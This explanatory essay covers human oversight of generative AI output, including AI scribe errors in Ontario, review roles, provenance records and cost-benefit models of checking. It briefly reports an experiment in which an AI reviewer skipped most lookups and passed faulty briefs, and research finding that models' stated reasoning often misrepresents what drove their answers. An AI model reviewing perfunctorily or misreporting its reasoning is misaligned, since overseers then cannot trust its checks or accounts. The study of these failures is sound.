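# Human oversight of generative AI outputs in institutions and the reasons for it

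## What human oversight of generated content means

Human oversight of generated content means having a person check, change, stop or reverse what a generative AI system produces. It has become part of some ordinary doctor's appointments in Ontario, Canada, where an "AI scribe" records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a structured medical note. OntarioMD, which advises physicians on digital tools, has issued guidelines under which the doctor reads the note and makes sure it is right before relying on it.

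The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) includes test results that show the kinds of errors a doctor has to catch. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every bidding supplier the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals graded the notes. Among the 20 suppliers that won approval, nine had systems that added things nobody had said, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found". Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and seventeen left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. These figures count systems that made errors on two recordings, so they do not give an error rate for notes in daily use. But accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, and a supplier could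 score zero on it and still win approval, which left much of the checking to the doctor. The province did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked the note, and the auditor recommended that it should.

### The basic terms

Generated content means text, images, music or video that a generative AI system produces. A fabrication, which many people call a hallucination, is a false statement, quotation or source that the system presents as real. The "no masses found" line is a fabrication because nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

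The reviewer checks a generated item, and the signatory accepts responsibility for it by name, whether or not they checked it. In a small clinic the same doctor does both, while in a larger office a junior may check the item and a senior sign it. California has tried to join the two roles for police reports. Under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, a "first draft" is the narrative that AI alone produced, and the "official report" is the final version that the officer signs. The signature verifies that the officer reviewed the contents, but it cannot show how closely.

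Answerability means that others can ask a person for reasons, and can blame or sanction that person if the reasons are bad. Its counterpart in publishing is editorial responsibility, the legal or professional responsibility for what a newspaper, broadcaster or studio puts out. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer catches. It is separate from answerability, because a person who signs off on content can be fully answerable for it even if they catch few of the faulty items.

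Definitions of oversight differ in how much they require. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' use of personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as requiring at least one person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The two standards overlap, and both require more than a person's presence.

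An institution does not always appoint the overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper, points out that commercial chatbot providers warn users that the system makes mistakes and advise them to check the answers. A clerk who asks a chatbot to draft a letter therefore becomes its overseer as well as its user, perhaps without noticing.

### Why fluent output can be false

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on a vast collection of documents. The model predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Further training on examples and ratings then steers the model towards answers people find useful. To write a letter, the model takes the request and any attached material,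 calculates how probable each possible next word is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the letter is complete. Many image generators instead start from random noise and remove it step by step until the picture fits the description.

This basic procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the facts, so the model produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones, and they read just as well. Developers can give the model better material by attaching a web search or a set of documents, but that doesn't guarantee accurate output. Most of the Ontario scribes got a drug wrong even though they had the whole conversation to draw on.

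According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), software used by police in Heber City, Utah, drafted an incident report from body-camera audio, picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. A second-hand account in the AI Incident Database places the episode in another Utah department, with a Harry Potter film on the television. Any reader would notice this error, but the wrong drug in a tidy clinical note is harder to catch because the sentence looks normal.

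When a human colleague writes clear, well-organised prose, it is some evidence of clear thinking. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about AI in policing, argue that this does not hold for generated text, because its persuasiveness is independent of its reliability and more persuasive text may even be less reliable. For the latter claim, they rely on experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. That result concerns models pushed to persuade, so it does not show that a well-written police summary is more likely to be wrong than a clumsy one. But if persuasiveness is independent of reliability, a reviewer has no reason to read well-written text faster.

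Asking the system to justify its answer does not solve this problem either. The justification is also generated text, and Relins and Birks cite research in which models' stated reasoning often failed to reflect what had determined the answer.

### A score and a page of prose

Before generative AI, a person supervising an AI tool usually looked at a score or a category. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Radiologists have worked with software that suggests a standard rating for each mammogram. Such outputs are easy to test because they take one of a few values. An analyst can run the tool on a thousand past cases, compare its answers with what happened, and report how often it errs, in which direction and for which groups of people. The supervisor then knows roughly how far to trust the tool, and adds information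 the tool lacked, such as a recent change in someone's circumstances.

Relins and Birks argue that no equivalent test exists for open-ended prose, because nobody has settled in advance what a correct page would be. The same fact can be worded in countless valid ways. Correct facts can also be used in a bad argument, or the page can dwell on a minor point and omit the one that mattered. For example, a clinical note might accurately describe a patient's knee pain, the examination and the prescription, but leave out her remark that she has stopped sleeping and sees no point in going on. A colleague who read the note the next day would find no false statement to mark.

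A reviewer can look for false sentences by going through the draft line by line, but to find what is missing she has to compare it with the recording, the case file or her own memory of the event. Memory may not be enough. Fortune (2024) described an Oklahoma City police sergeant whose AI tool drafted a report on an hour-long search for suspects. He judged the report completely accurate, although it included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which he did not remember hearing. The detail may well have been right, but he would have needed the audio to confirm or correct it.

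Relins and Birks conclude that a reviewer can spot an error in a generated analysis only if she already knows the correct analysis or works it out independently, so the system's contribution is either redundant or can be properly checked only by doing the work again. But the work of checking depends on what the reviewer already knows and what she can consult. The dilemma is real for a summary of a 400-page file that she has never opened. It has much less force for a doctor checking a note about a patient she saw ten minutes earlier, which she can read faster than she could type, or for a lawyer checking a legal citation, which takes a minute or two to look up.

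The difference between scores and generated text can also be overstated. Relins and Birks concede that the older tools have a record of failure in criminal justice, and a score's error rate is known only if someone has measured it. Institutions can measure errors in generated text too if they first decide which errors count, as the graders in Ontario did with drugs and symptoms, but they cannot get a single figure that covers everything that might be wrong with a page. Measuring a reviewer's detection rate likewise requires someone to decide first which items were faulty.

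### In, on and over the loop

People who design oversight commonly distinguish three positions by how close the person stands to the single item.

A human in the loop must approve each item before it takes effect. The California officer has this role, since the text is only a draft until an officer signs it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* uses the phrase more loosely, for any arrangement in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, so it helps to ask which sense a supplier means.

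A person on the loop, by contrast, watches the system at work and steps in when something looks wrong. The system's output goes ahead unless she stops it. For example, an employee is on the loop if she monitors a city's chatbot as it answers residents and takes over when a conversation goes wrong.

A human over the loop sets the rules for use and reviews overall results, but may never read individual items. Supply Ontario did this when it tested scribes and decided which suppliers to approve. Names for this position vary. The European Commission's expert group on AI called its version "human-in-command" in its 2019 guidelines, which In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* summarises. That version includes the power to decide whether to use the system at all.

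*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes how each position can fail. A person who approves every item starts rubber-stamping as the volume grows, a person who watches loses attention, and a person who reviews totals learns late about harm to an individual. The paper advises combining the positions according to what is at stake. Ontario in effect had two, an agency over the loop and a doctor in it, and the agency's loose oversight added to the doctor's load. Darapaneni and colleagues also observe that designers made all three positions for classifiers, which give a person one output at a time. The positions don't suit an AI agent that carries out a long task in many steps as well, because nobody can approve every step.

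### Where the loop came from, and the charge of "humanwashing"

The loop was originally a literal control circuit. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the image to a 1978 paper by Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks on the remote control of undersea machines, which may contain one of the earliest drawings of it. In such a machine, sensors pass information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors, and the motors' action changes what the sensors pick up next. Under what Sheridan and his co-authors called supervisory control, the machine runs this circuit by itself, while a distant operator monitors the information it sends back and can send commands to take over or reprogram it.

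Wilson and colleagues object that most AI systems used for decisions have no such return path. Information comes in from many places, but the result does not routinely go back to them. Wilson and colleagues add that everyday English causes further confusion, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only keeping her informed, without expecting her to act. Someone who hears that a human is in the loop may picture an operator controlling the system when that person merely receives copies.

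They therefore use the word "humanwashing", modelled on greenwashing, for reassuring language about human involvement that puts a system in the best light. Ontario offers a case to test the term on. In 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026), the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, says that practitioners will always review the notes before a decision is made. He may be right about most doctors, but he does not say what they compare the notes with or how anyone would know if they had skipped the review, and the province had not required even a recorded confirmation. CJME reported that when the auditor general, Shelley Spence, saw her own doctor use a scribe during her visit, she asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards.

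*Humanwashing* is a conceptual paper and does not measure how often the phrase misleads. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026), a paper on interface design, similarly objects that many deployed systems reduce oversight to one review step or a nominal approval screen with little power to intervene. The objection to the loop metaphor itself is weaker where people draft with AI, because a reviewer who sends a text back with instructions and receives a new version is in something very like a loop. It is still reasonable to ask, as Wilson and colleagues do, who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening changes anything.

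Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, remains a problem even when those questions have good answers. The EDPS argues that if a reviewer approves an item mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person is formally responsible for it.

Institutions give four reasons for having a person there, and a review that serves one of them may do nothing for another:

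- A person may catch the wrong drug or the missing symptom before it does harm, which requires a reviewer who actually finds faults.
- Someone must be answerable for the item, which requires a signatory who can give reasons for it and bear the consequences if they are bad.
- Human dignity calls for recognition respect, the respect due to every person simply as a person, whatever their merits, and that may require another human being's real attention.
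- Some people have a right to a human decision, a claim that a human being make certain decisions about them or be available to review them, which requires a reviewer with the power to change the result.

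## What supervisors do with text, images, music and video

Suppose a city health department wants more residents over 40 to have their blood pressure checked. It offers free checks at five of the city's nine libraries on Tuesdays and Thursdays in March. Its communications team uses generative AI to make a leaflet, a poster picture and a 90-second film, and buys a jingle from an agency that composes with AI but has promised a human singer. A real department would probably tell anyone who asked that a person reviews everything, but that could refer to four different jobs.

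The editor changes an item until it is fit to use. The approver releases it or stops it. The monitor samples output, usually after release, to find out how well the arrangement works. The complaints handler takes reports of mistakes and gets them corrected. The editor and the approver are in the loop. The monitor is on the loop if she can still stop an item and over the loop if she only reviews results. The complaints handler fits none of these positions, because her work starts after the item has taken effect.

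| Job | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | To change anything in the item or throw it away | The source material, the instructions someone gave the AI system, and access to people who know the subject | Enough to check every claim, which may take longer than writing the item |
| Approver | To refuse release, even if that delays the campaign | What the editor checked and could not check, proof of permissions, and who will see the item | Enough to go through the final version in full and get answers to questions |
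| Monitor | To call in any item and ask for a halt | A random sample, plus a record of edits and rejections | Regular hours that deadlines don't eat into |
| Complaints handler | To correct or withdraw an item and tell people about it | The released version, its sources, and a list of where it went | A quick first reply, then enough to investigate |

In a small office, one person has to do several of these jobs, and different combinations carry different risks. An editor who has just corrected a dozen mistakes may be too confident in the text to approve it carefully. A complaints handler who approved the item has a reason to defend it. Whoever does the monitoring needs to draw a random sample, because a sample of flagged items contains none of the faults that everyone missed.

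A newsletter commentary, *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, adds competence and organisational support to the authority, information and time that reviewers need. It also points out that a reviewer may appear to make the final decision when the system has already framed the issue. For example, if the software drafts a leaflet about how frightening strokes are, the reviewer can fix every sentence without considering a leaflet about how quick the check is. To consider that alternative, she would need to see the original brief as well as the draft.

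### The four jobs in NIST's profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile for generative AI in July 2024, as a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk. The profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), consists largely of tables of suggested actions, each marked with the groups of people it concerns. Organisations use it voluntarily. NIST says on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it is revising the general framework.

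NIST's groups don't match the four jobs one to one. NIST's *Appendix A*, which defines the groups, includes in "operation and monitoring" users who interpret or incorporate the system's output, along with auditors, compliance experts and managers. The officer who edits the leaflet and the auditor who samples a year's leaflets are both in that group. A department that assigns "operation and monitoring" to a team still has to decide who edits and who samples.

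Approval in the profile mostly applies to systems rather than individual outputs. NIST advises organisations to set minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision before deployment, and to share test results with the people who have authority to release the system. It lists the thresholds as a matter for "governance and oversight", which consists of senior management and the board. For generated items, NIST recommends human moderation where appropriate and in settings where models perform poorly. A city could reasonably read this as permission to approve a text generator once and then publish its leaflets without approving each one. That might be adequate for notices about library opening hours, but a person needs to approve each leaflet that contains medical advice.

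NIST gives the monitor more definite tasks, such as having people label denigrating content by hand in a sample of the system's traffic and recording cases in which an operator overrides the system. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* describes a design for generated medication instructions in which the monitor similarly tracks how often the software sends outputs for human review and which kinds of fault reviewers keep correcting. An increase in reviews or repeated corrections may mean that the system has started to drift. This monitoring plan is plausible, but the paper reports no user study to support it.

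NIST asks for complaint channels with thorough instructions and some form of recourse, and for the time and resources to run them. Its definition of affected people includes those who never interact with the system. That includes everyone who only picks up the leaflet. They can't use a feedback button inside the text generator, so they need a telephone number on the leaflet.

### Text

A draft leaflet has 400 words and reads well. The editor checks its claims first, because a false one may invalidate the paragraph around it, and checks the tone last, because every correction changes the wording.

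NIST uses the term "confabulation" for false output, and also for output that departs from the material supplied or contradicts what came before it. These errors take different amounts of work to find. The draft says on page one that residents can walk in without an appointment and on page two that they must book online, which anyone can notice by reading. It also says there will be nurses at "all city libraries", and the editor has to compare this with the department's plan, which lists five, to see the mistake. The plan can't be used to check the claim that one adult in three has high blood pressure, so the editor has to find a health survey and see which country, year and definition of high blood pressure the figure belongs to.

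The editor checks quotations next. The draft includes an encouraging remark from Dr Amina Hale, a cardiologist at the city hospital, so the editor rings the hospital. If nobody of that name works there, the editor removes the quotation. If she does, the editor must still ask whether she said it and whether she agrees to appear in the leaflet.

To check a source, the editor confirms that the title exists, opens the document, finds the passage and reads enough of it to see whether it supports the claim. NIST recommends verifying citations before a system goes into use and while it is running, and warns that invented citations can lead people to trust a wrong answer.

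To catch omissions, the editor lists what the leaflet must contain before she opens the draft. A nurse would put at least two warnings on that list: anyone with chest pain should call an ambulance rather than wait for a library session, and nobody should stop taking blood pressure tablets because of one normal reading. The draft omits both. Software can help once someone has drawn up the list. In *Human Oversight-by-Design*, text goes to a human reviewer if it lacks a safety warning or doesn't match the recorded dose.

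A search for names and telephone numbers can miss private data. Suppose a colleague pasted in some patients' stories for the system to draw on, and the draft leaflet now features a 52-year-old bus driver who collapsed at the Harbour depot. The leaflet doesn't name him, but everyone at the depot will know who he is. NIST notes that models can also infer sensitive facts by combining scattered pieces of information, even facts that nobody typed in, and the search will miss those too. The editor has to ask who could recognise the person described, and she may need somebody from the clinic to tell her.

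She can mostly judge tone by reading the leaflet. She needs no outside evidence to see that "Your lifestyle may already be killing you" has to be cut. For subtler cases, she could show the leaflet to a few residents it is meant for, since they will notice condescension that the department may miss.

### Images

NIST notes that fabrication is mostly a problem for text, because users may want invented content in images, audio or video. A cartoon heart on a poster, for example, doesn't need to depict a real one. An editor therefore has to decide whether viewers will take a picture as an illustration or as a record of something that happened.

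The department's picture looks like a photograph of a nurse taking a man's blood pressure in the entrance hall of the Central Library, with a cheerful queue behind him.

The editor first checks the people in the image. She cannot tell by looking whether a face belongs to a real person, so she needs to know whether a colleague gave the system a photograph to work from. An image search may also turn up a close match. If the nurse is based on a real employee, the department needs that employee's consent to this use. Her agreement to a staff portrait some years ago doesn't cover an invented scene in which she treats a patient.

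The picture shows a queue that has never formed, because the checks haven't started. With a caption such as "Residents flock to free checks", it would be a false report, and many people would think it showed a real event even without a caption. The department could label the picture, use an obvious drawing instead, or wait until March and send a photographer.

Visible oddities, such as a garbled sign or a hand with six fingers, can show that something is wrong with an image, but their absence doesn't show that it is genuine. Experiments are needed to measure how often people recognise generated pictures. Even a trustworthy sender can pass on a misleading image. According to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, newspapers around the world were fooled by an AI-manipulated image that a Thai police force had posted with the false claim that detectives had dressed as showgirls for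 a drugs raid. An editor who checked only that the picture came from the police would have approved it, because spotting the problem required separate evidence of the raid.

Some faults are obvious to anyone who knows the subject. In the library picture, the blood pressure cuff is wrapped over the man's coat sleeve and his legs are crossed. A nurse would recognize that either mistake can cause a bad reading, but a designer might notice only a warm scene. Catching such faults is work for the people NIST calls domain experts, and it takes one of them half a minute.

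Stereotypes often show only across a set of pictures, such as a year of posters without a male nurse or a Black patient. NIST reports that image generators underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when users asked for doctors, lawyers, judges or chief executives, and had trouble producing a non-stereotyped picture even on request. These findings date from 2024 or earlier, and newer generators may behave differently. Checking for stereotypes is still partly the monitor's job, because she sees the whole set.

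### Origin records and detection software

The editor's last check on a picture is its origin record, if the file has one. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a widely used format for these records. C2PA (2025) describes its "Content Credential" as a structure that records where a file came from and is cryptographically bound to that file. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard record must show whether the file was newly created or opened from an existing one for editing. "Created" covers both camera shots and pictures from generative models, so if the new file has content, the record must also include a field for the type of source, which the editor can read.

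C2PA states that a provenance record can be judged only on whether it is well formed and free of tampering, not on whether its contents are true. If someone alters a file without updating its record, C2PA allows a later signer to attach a new one, and people can then trust the file if they trust that signer. The record is therefore about as reliable as the editor's reasons for trusting whoever signed it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) argues that the specifications fall short. An editor can also infer little from a missing record, because the file may have come from an older camera.

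Detection software estimates whether a machine made a file. The department doesn't need it for its own leaflet, since it knows how the leaflet was made. But it might use the software to check the jingle, because the agency promised a human singer.

Press Gazette and the software company Flip-Pay have developed a newsroom tool that checks text, images, video and audio for AI-generated material inside the publishing system and warns the editor before release. Press Gazette sells the tool, and the accuracy figures come from the firms that supply the detectors. One of them, Identifai, reports 99.8% accuracy for generated images and 91.8% for cloned or synthetic voices in its own tests. Another, Pangram, claims one false alarm in 10,000 for text.

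A voice detector with 91.8% accuracy can still give mostly false warnings when synthetic clips are rare. Suppose it errs equally often on real and synthetic voices, and a radio station runs 1,000 clips through it, ten of them synthetic. It catches about nine of the ten but also flags about 81 of the 990 real voices, so roughly nine warnings in ten are wrong. At 99.8% accuracy, it would give about two false warnings and ten correct ones. NIST recommends that organisations evaluate both false positives and false negatives when they measure how reliable their authentication methods are, and a buyer should ask for both figures. False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. NIST's references include a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-native English Writers*.

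NIST cautioned in its draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) that no labelling or detection technique is a comprehensive solution, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, agreed in its comment on the draft (CDT, 2024). Both kinds of tool concern how a file was made, so a reviewer can't use them to determine whether a generated leaflet is accurate or a genuine photograph has a false caption. A warning gives an editor reason to make a telephone call, but the other checks are still necessary after a clean result.

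### Music

An editor reviewing a 20-second AI-generated jingle first listens for likeness to existing recordings, because a borrowed tune may mean starting again. Two colleagues say that the chorus reminds them of something. That is a good reason to investigate, but it can't settle whether the system copied anything. If nobody had recognised the tune, it could still have been copied from a song that nobody in the room knew.

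To judge whether a generated track copies an existing song, the editor needs evidence from outside the recording. Matching software can compare the file with a catalogue, although it finds a copied recording more easily than a familiar melody in a new arrangement. A musician can compare the two tunes directly. The easiest evidence to get is the agency's record of its instructions to the system. If someone typed the name of a band, the editor knows whose songs to compare. NIST warns that output which reproduces memorised training material could infringe copyright, but says the legal status of merely similar output is debated, so the final judgement falls to a lawyer.

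The editor next checks the voice, which sounds like a singer well known in the city and which the department's detection software marks as synthetic. Neither the resemblance nor the software's result is proof, so she asks the agency who sang and requests the raw recording of the session. If the voice turns out to be artificial, she asks which recordings the agency used to make it and whether the singer gave written permission for this campaign. Even a lawful imitation can embarrass the department, because listeners will assume that the singer supports the message.

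The song's lyrics need to be written down so that the editor can check them. The chorus reads "Two minutes at the library and your heart's all right", which is a false medical claim, since a blood pressure check can't show that the heart is healthy. The editor would have struck the line out of the leaflet at once, but several people missed it when it was set to a bouncy tune. After checking the written lyrics, she listens to the song again to find out whether the words are clear, since "forty" and "fourteen" are easy to confuse on a car radio.

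An agency's contract with a music generator may allow a jingle to be used online but not in broadcast advertising. The approver cannot tell this by listening, so they should see the terms before the jingle goes to a radio station. NIST recommends that contracts specify who owns the content, how it may be used, and what the supplier must disclose about its origin. The file containing the contract should also record who wrote the words, who sang, and which parts a machine produced. Legal requirements on copyright and labelling depend on the country and the use.

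### Video

The film combines everything so far. It animates the library scene, plays the jingle underneath, and adds a narrator and subtitles. At 25 frames a second, 90 seconds of film contain 2,250 frames, and faults can appear within a single frame or in the changes between frames.

An editor can search the leaflet for "40" in a second or two, but she has to play the whole film to find every age limit in it. A transcript helps with the speech but leaves out the pictures, and if software generated the transcript, she has to check that too. Playing the film at double speed saves time but makes it easy to miss the details that matter, such as a caption that stays up for a second.

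It helps to watch a video several times, with a different task each time. The editor first watches as a resident would, to see what impression the film leaves. The second time, she mutes the sound and checks the people, places and continuity. The cuff is on the man's left arm in one shot and his right in the next, and the name on the nurse's badge changes. These errors do no medical harm, but viewers who notice them may stop believing the rest. The third time, she ignores the picture and listens to the narration, the voice and the music.

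On the fourth viewing, the editor checks the subtitles against the approved script. The narrator correctly invites everyone "over forty", but the subtitle says "over 14". A hearing viewer will probably work out the right age, but a deaf viewer gets only the wrong one. The editor then pauses at every piece of on-screen text, including the map of libraries at the end.

Four full viewings of the 90-second film take six minutes, not counting pauses, and four viewings of a ten-minute film would take forty. The institution can also use the running time as a crude check on its approvers. If the log shows that someone approved the film 30 seconds after opening it, they can't have watched it all at normal speed, though a longer gap doesn't show that they paid attention.

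Length also affects sampling. A monitor who watches a random tenth of the city's total film footage will catch only about a tenth of the faults that last a second. If she instead watches one film in ten in full, she will still miss the faults in the films she skips, but she can judge continuity and notice where the speech contradicts the pictures.

### When a mistake gets out

On the second Tuesday in March, a woman rang the number on the leaflet to say she had taken the bus to the Westgate library for a check and found no nurse there. The complaints handler looked at the leaflet, which was correct because the editor had fixed its list of libraries. But the woman had seen the film, which was based on the earlier draft and ended with a map that still showed all nine libraries. The editor had checked that the map was legible but hadn't compared it with the plan.

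The handler can tell the caller where to go on Thursday, but to prevent more wasted journeys she needs the list of places where the video was shown or posted. If she has the authority to act without waiting for a meeting, she can replace it on the department's website and the library screens that afternoon. A neighbourhood group has posted its own copy, which she can only ask the group to replace. A leaflet would have been harder to correct because nobody can recall printed copies from people's homes, which is a reason to give the approver more time with print.

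NIST recommends keeping a record of reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts. With the handler's entry, the monitor can look for the same fault in the department's other films, and the editor starts comparing maps with the plan too. A correction would have helped the bus driver from the Harbour depot less. If his story had gone out, the handler could have withdrawn the leaflet the same day, but his colleagues would still know about his heart.

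## Preventing errors and keeping someone answerable

The two reasons institutions give most often for human review, usually together, are that an error could hurt someone and that somebody has to answer for it if it does. A health department would probably give both for having a person read every AI-written leaflet. Catching errors is less valuable when there are fewer to catch, but a resident who followed bad advice deserves an explanation even if the department's other leaflets were perfect.

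### When a check pays

As far as preventing errors goes, checking an item pays when

error rate × detection rate × harm per error > cost of the check.

The expected benefit of a check is the harm it prevents on an average item. Suppose 5% of the letters an office generates contain an error, the reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones, an error that gets out does 200 units of harm, and a check uses 4 units. These figures are invented, and the units could be pounds or minutes. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6, which is more than the 4 units the check uses. If the office buys a better model that errs 2% of the time, the benefit falls to 0.02 × 0.6 × 200 = 2.4, which is less than 4. The break-even error rate is 4 ÷ (0.6 × 200), or about 3.3%.

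This reason for review therefore weakens as systems improve. An office with no other reason should expect to stop checking some kinds of letter eventually, unless it also starts using the system for more serious work. If its managers would keep checking however good the model became, they have another reason for review.

Few offices can put a figure on the harm a misleading letter does. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, instead calculates how much harm an error must do to change the decision. It applies the method to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be beyond it. Those who also received an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using the tool was worthwhile only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47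 minutes. Managers can often judge whether a wrong answer would take longer than that to fix, even if they cannot give an exact figure. In the invented office, with the better model, checking becomes worthwhile again if an error does harm worth more than 333.

Errors often harm someone other than the party that pays for the check. A clinic pays for a doctor's reading time, but the patient takes the wrong drug if an error is missed. If the clinic counts only its own losses from an error, say 50 of the 200, it calculates the check's benefit as 1.5 at the original error rate and drops a check that was worth making.

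### Where the numbers come from

The error rate depends on what people count as an error. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes, found that the share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. An office has to use the same standard to count errors and to estimate the harm per error. If nearly every note counts as faulty, many of the faults are presumably trivial, and an estimate of 200 per error would be far too high.

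An average accuracy rate can also hide a task that the system does poorly. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, reports a model that was 92.7% accurate across all tests but only 31.9% accurate at reconciling accounts.

The detection rate in the formula has to count only errors that the reviewer both notices and fixes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food-assistance programme, separates the two steps. In its central case, AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so flagging leads to the correction of 64% of detectable errors. Failed corrections still take up reviewers' time.

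Detection may also get worse as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI in fields where mistakes have severe consequences, points out that human inspectors are more likely to miss targets that are rare. If the better model lowered the office's detection rate from 60% to 40%, the benefit of a check would be only 1.6. An office therefore can't assume that a reviewer will catch the same share of errors after an upgrade.

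Total errors can rise even when the error rate falls. An office that writes 1,000 letters with a 5% error rate produces 50 faulty ones before any checking. If AI lets it write 3,000 with a 2% error rate, it produces 60. Even if the office is right to stop reading each letter, it may have more harm to prevent, perhaps by correcting the template.

So far the check has taken a fixed time, but reviewers can read faster or slower. Lijo models checking as a search in which finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/5). He assumes that repairing an error takes ten minutes and that missing one loses 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile above an error rate of 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time in minutes is 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%), which gives about nine minutes at an error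 rate of 5% and a little over four at 2%.

In both cases, 0.85% of the items still go out with an error. Until the system is good enough to use unchecked, improving it saves the reviewer time but does not make the released work more accurate. This result assumes at most one error per draft, repairs that always work, and a reviewer who knows the true error rate. Lijo has not tested it on people.

Knowing the error rate is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Lijo ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked financial briefs drafted by another AI system. When 30% of the drafts were faulty but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment covers a single AI model, so it isn't direct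 evidence about human reviewers, but a person who believes a supplier's optimistic figure has the same reason to check less.

An office that wants to stop checking therefore has to check many items first. Lijo estimates how many with a rule from medical statistics. Dividing three by the break-even error rate gives the approximate number of consecutive error-free audits needed for 95% confidence that the true error rate is below break-even. That is about 90 letters for the invented office and 352 drafts in Lijo's own example, all of the same kind of work.

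### When reviewers spoil correct items

Reviewers also change things that were right. An editor may "correct" an unusual but accurate dose, or delete a real expert's name because it sounds made up. Lijo's model omits these mistakes because its reviewers never raise false alarms and every draft they repair is sound.

The expected harm per item is the share of items that are correct, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer spoils and the harm each spoiled item does. If the reviewer spoils 1% of correct letters and a spoiled letter does the same harm as any other faulty one, the expected harm at an error rate of 5% is 0.95 × 0.01 × 200 = 1.9 per letter. The net benefit falls from 6 to 4.1, barely more than the cost of the check. At an error rate of 2%, it falls from 2.4 to 0.44. If the reviewer spoils 2% of correct letters at that lower error rate, the check does an expected harm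 of 3.92 per letter to prevent harm of 2.4, and the office would be better off without it even if it were free.

These rates are invented too. An office can measure its own by keeping the original drafts and checking a sample of edits against the source material. It could also set a limit, as Nie and Ye (2026) do in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* for software that screens AI-generated scientific solutions before experts see them. The software should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the wrongful rejection of valid ones below a fixed rate.

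### The responsibility gap

None of these sums has a term for who answers when an error gets through. (They also leave out anything a person might lose when a machine decides her case correctly, which is a matter of dignity.)

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator has control and is responsible as long as the machine behaves as specified. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded.

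This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody in the building had told it to. Matthias concludes that no one had enough control to be justly held responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap.

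The lift is not an exact parallel, because text generators don't necessarily learn from each letter they write. But neither the developer nor the office can predict which sentence will be false. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap in such software as a mismatch between people's formal responsibility and their actual control. It proposes that engineers write human oversight into a system's specification, as they already do with security and privacy. In a small test of the method, experts gave the resulting specifications higher average scores on six of seven measures of quality, but most of the participants were students, and the method has not yet been shown to work on an industrial project.

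In a footnote, Matthias considered having a human expert verify what the machine produces and take responsibility for it. He rejected this "trivial solution", giving the example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where there is no senior pathologist. He added that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. That last point doesn't hold for much generated content. Ontario's doctors, for example, use AI scribes to save themselves the typing, and they are in the room anyway. The province in effect relies on the trivial solution, which closes the responsibility gap only if the doctor has the control that Matthias requires. This means that she remembers or can look up what the patient said and has time to change the note.

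### Meaningful human control and the moral crumple zone

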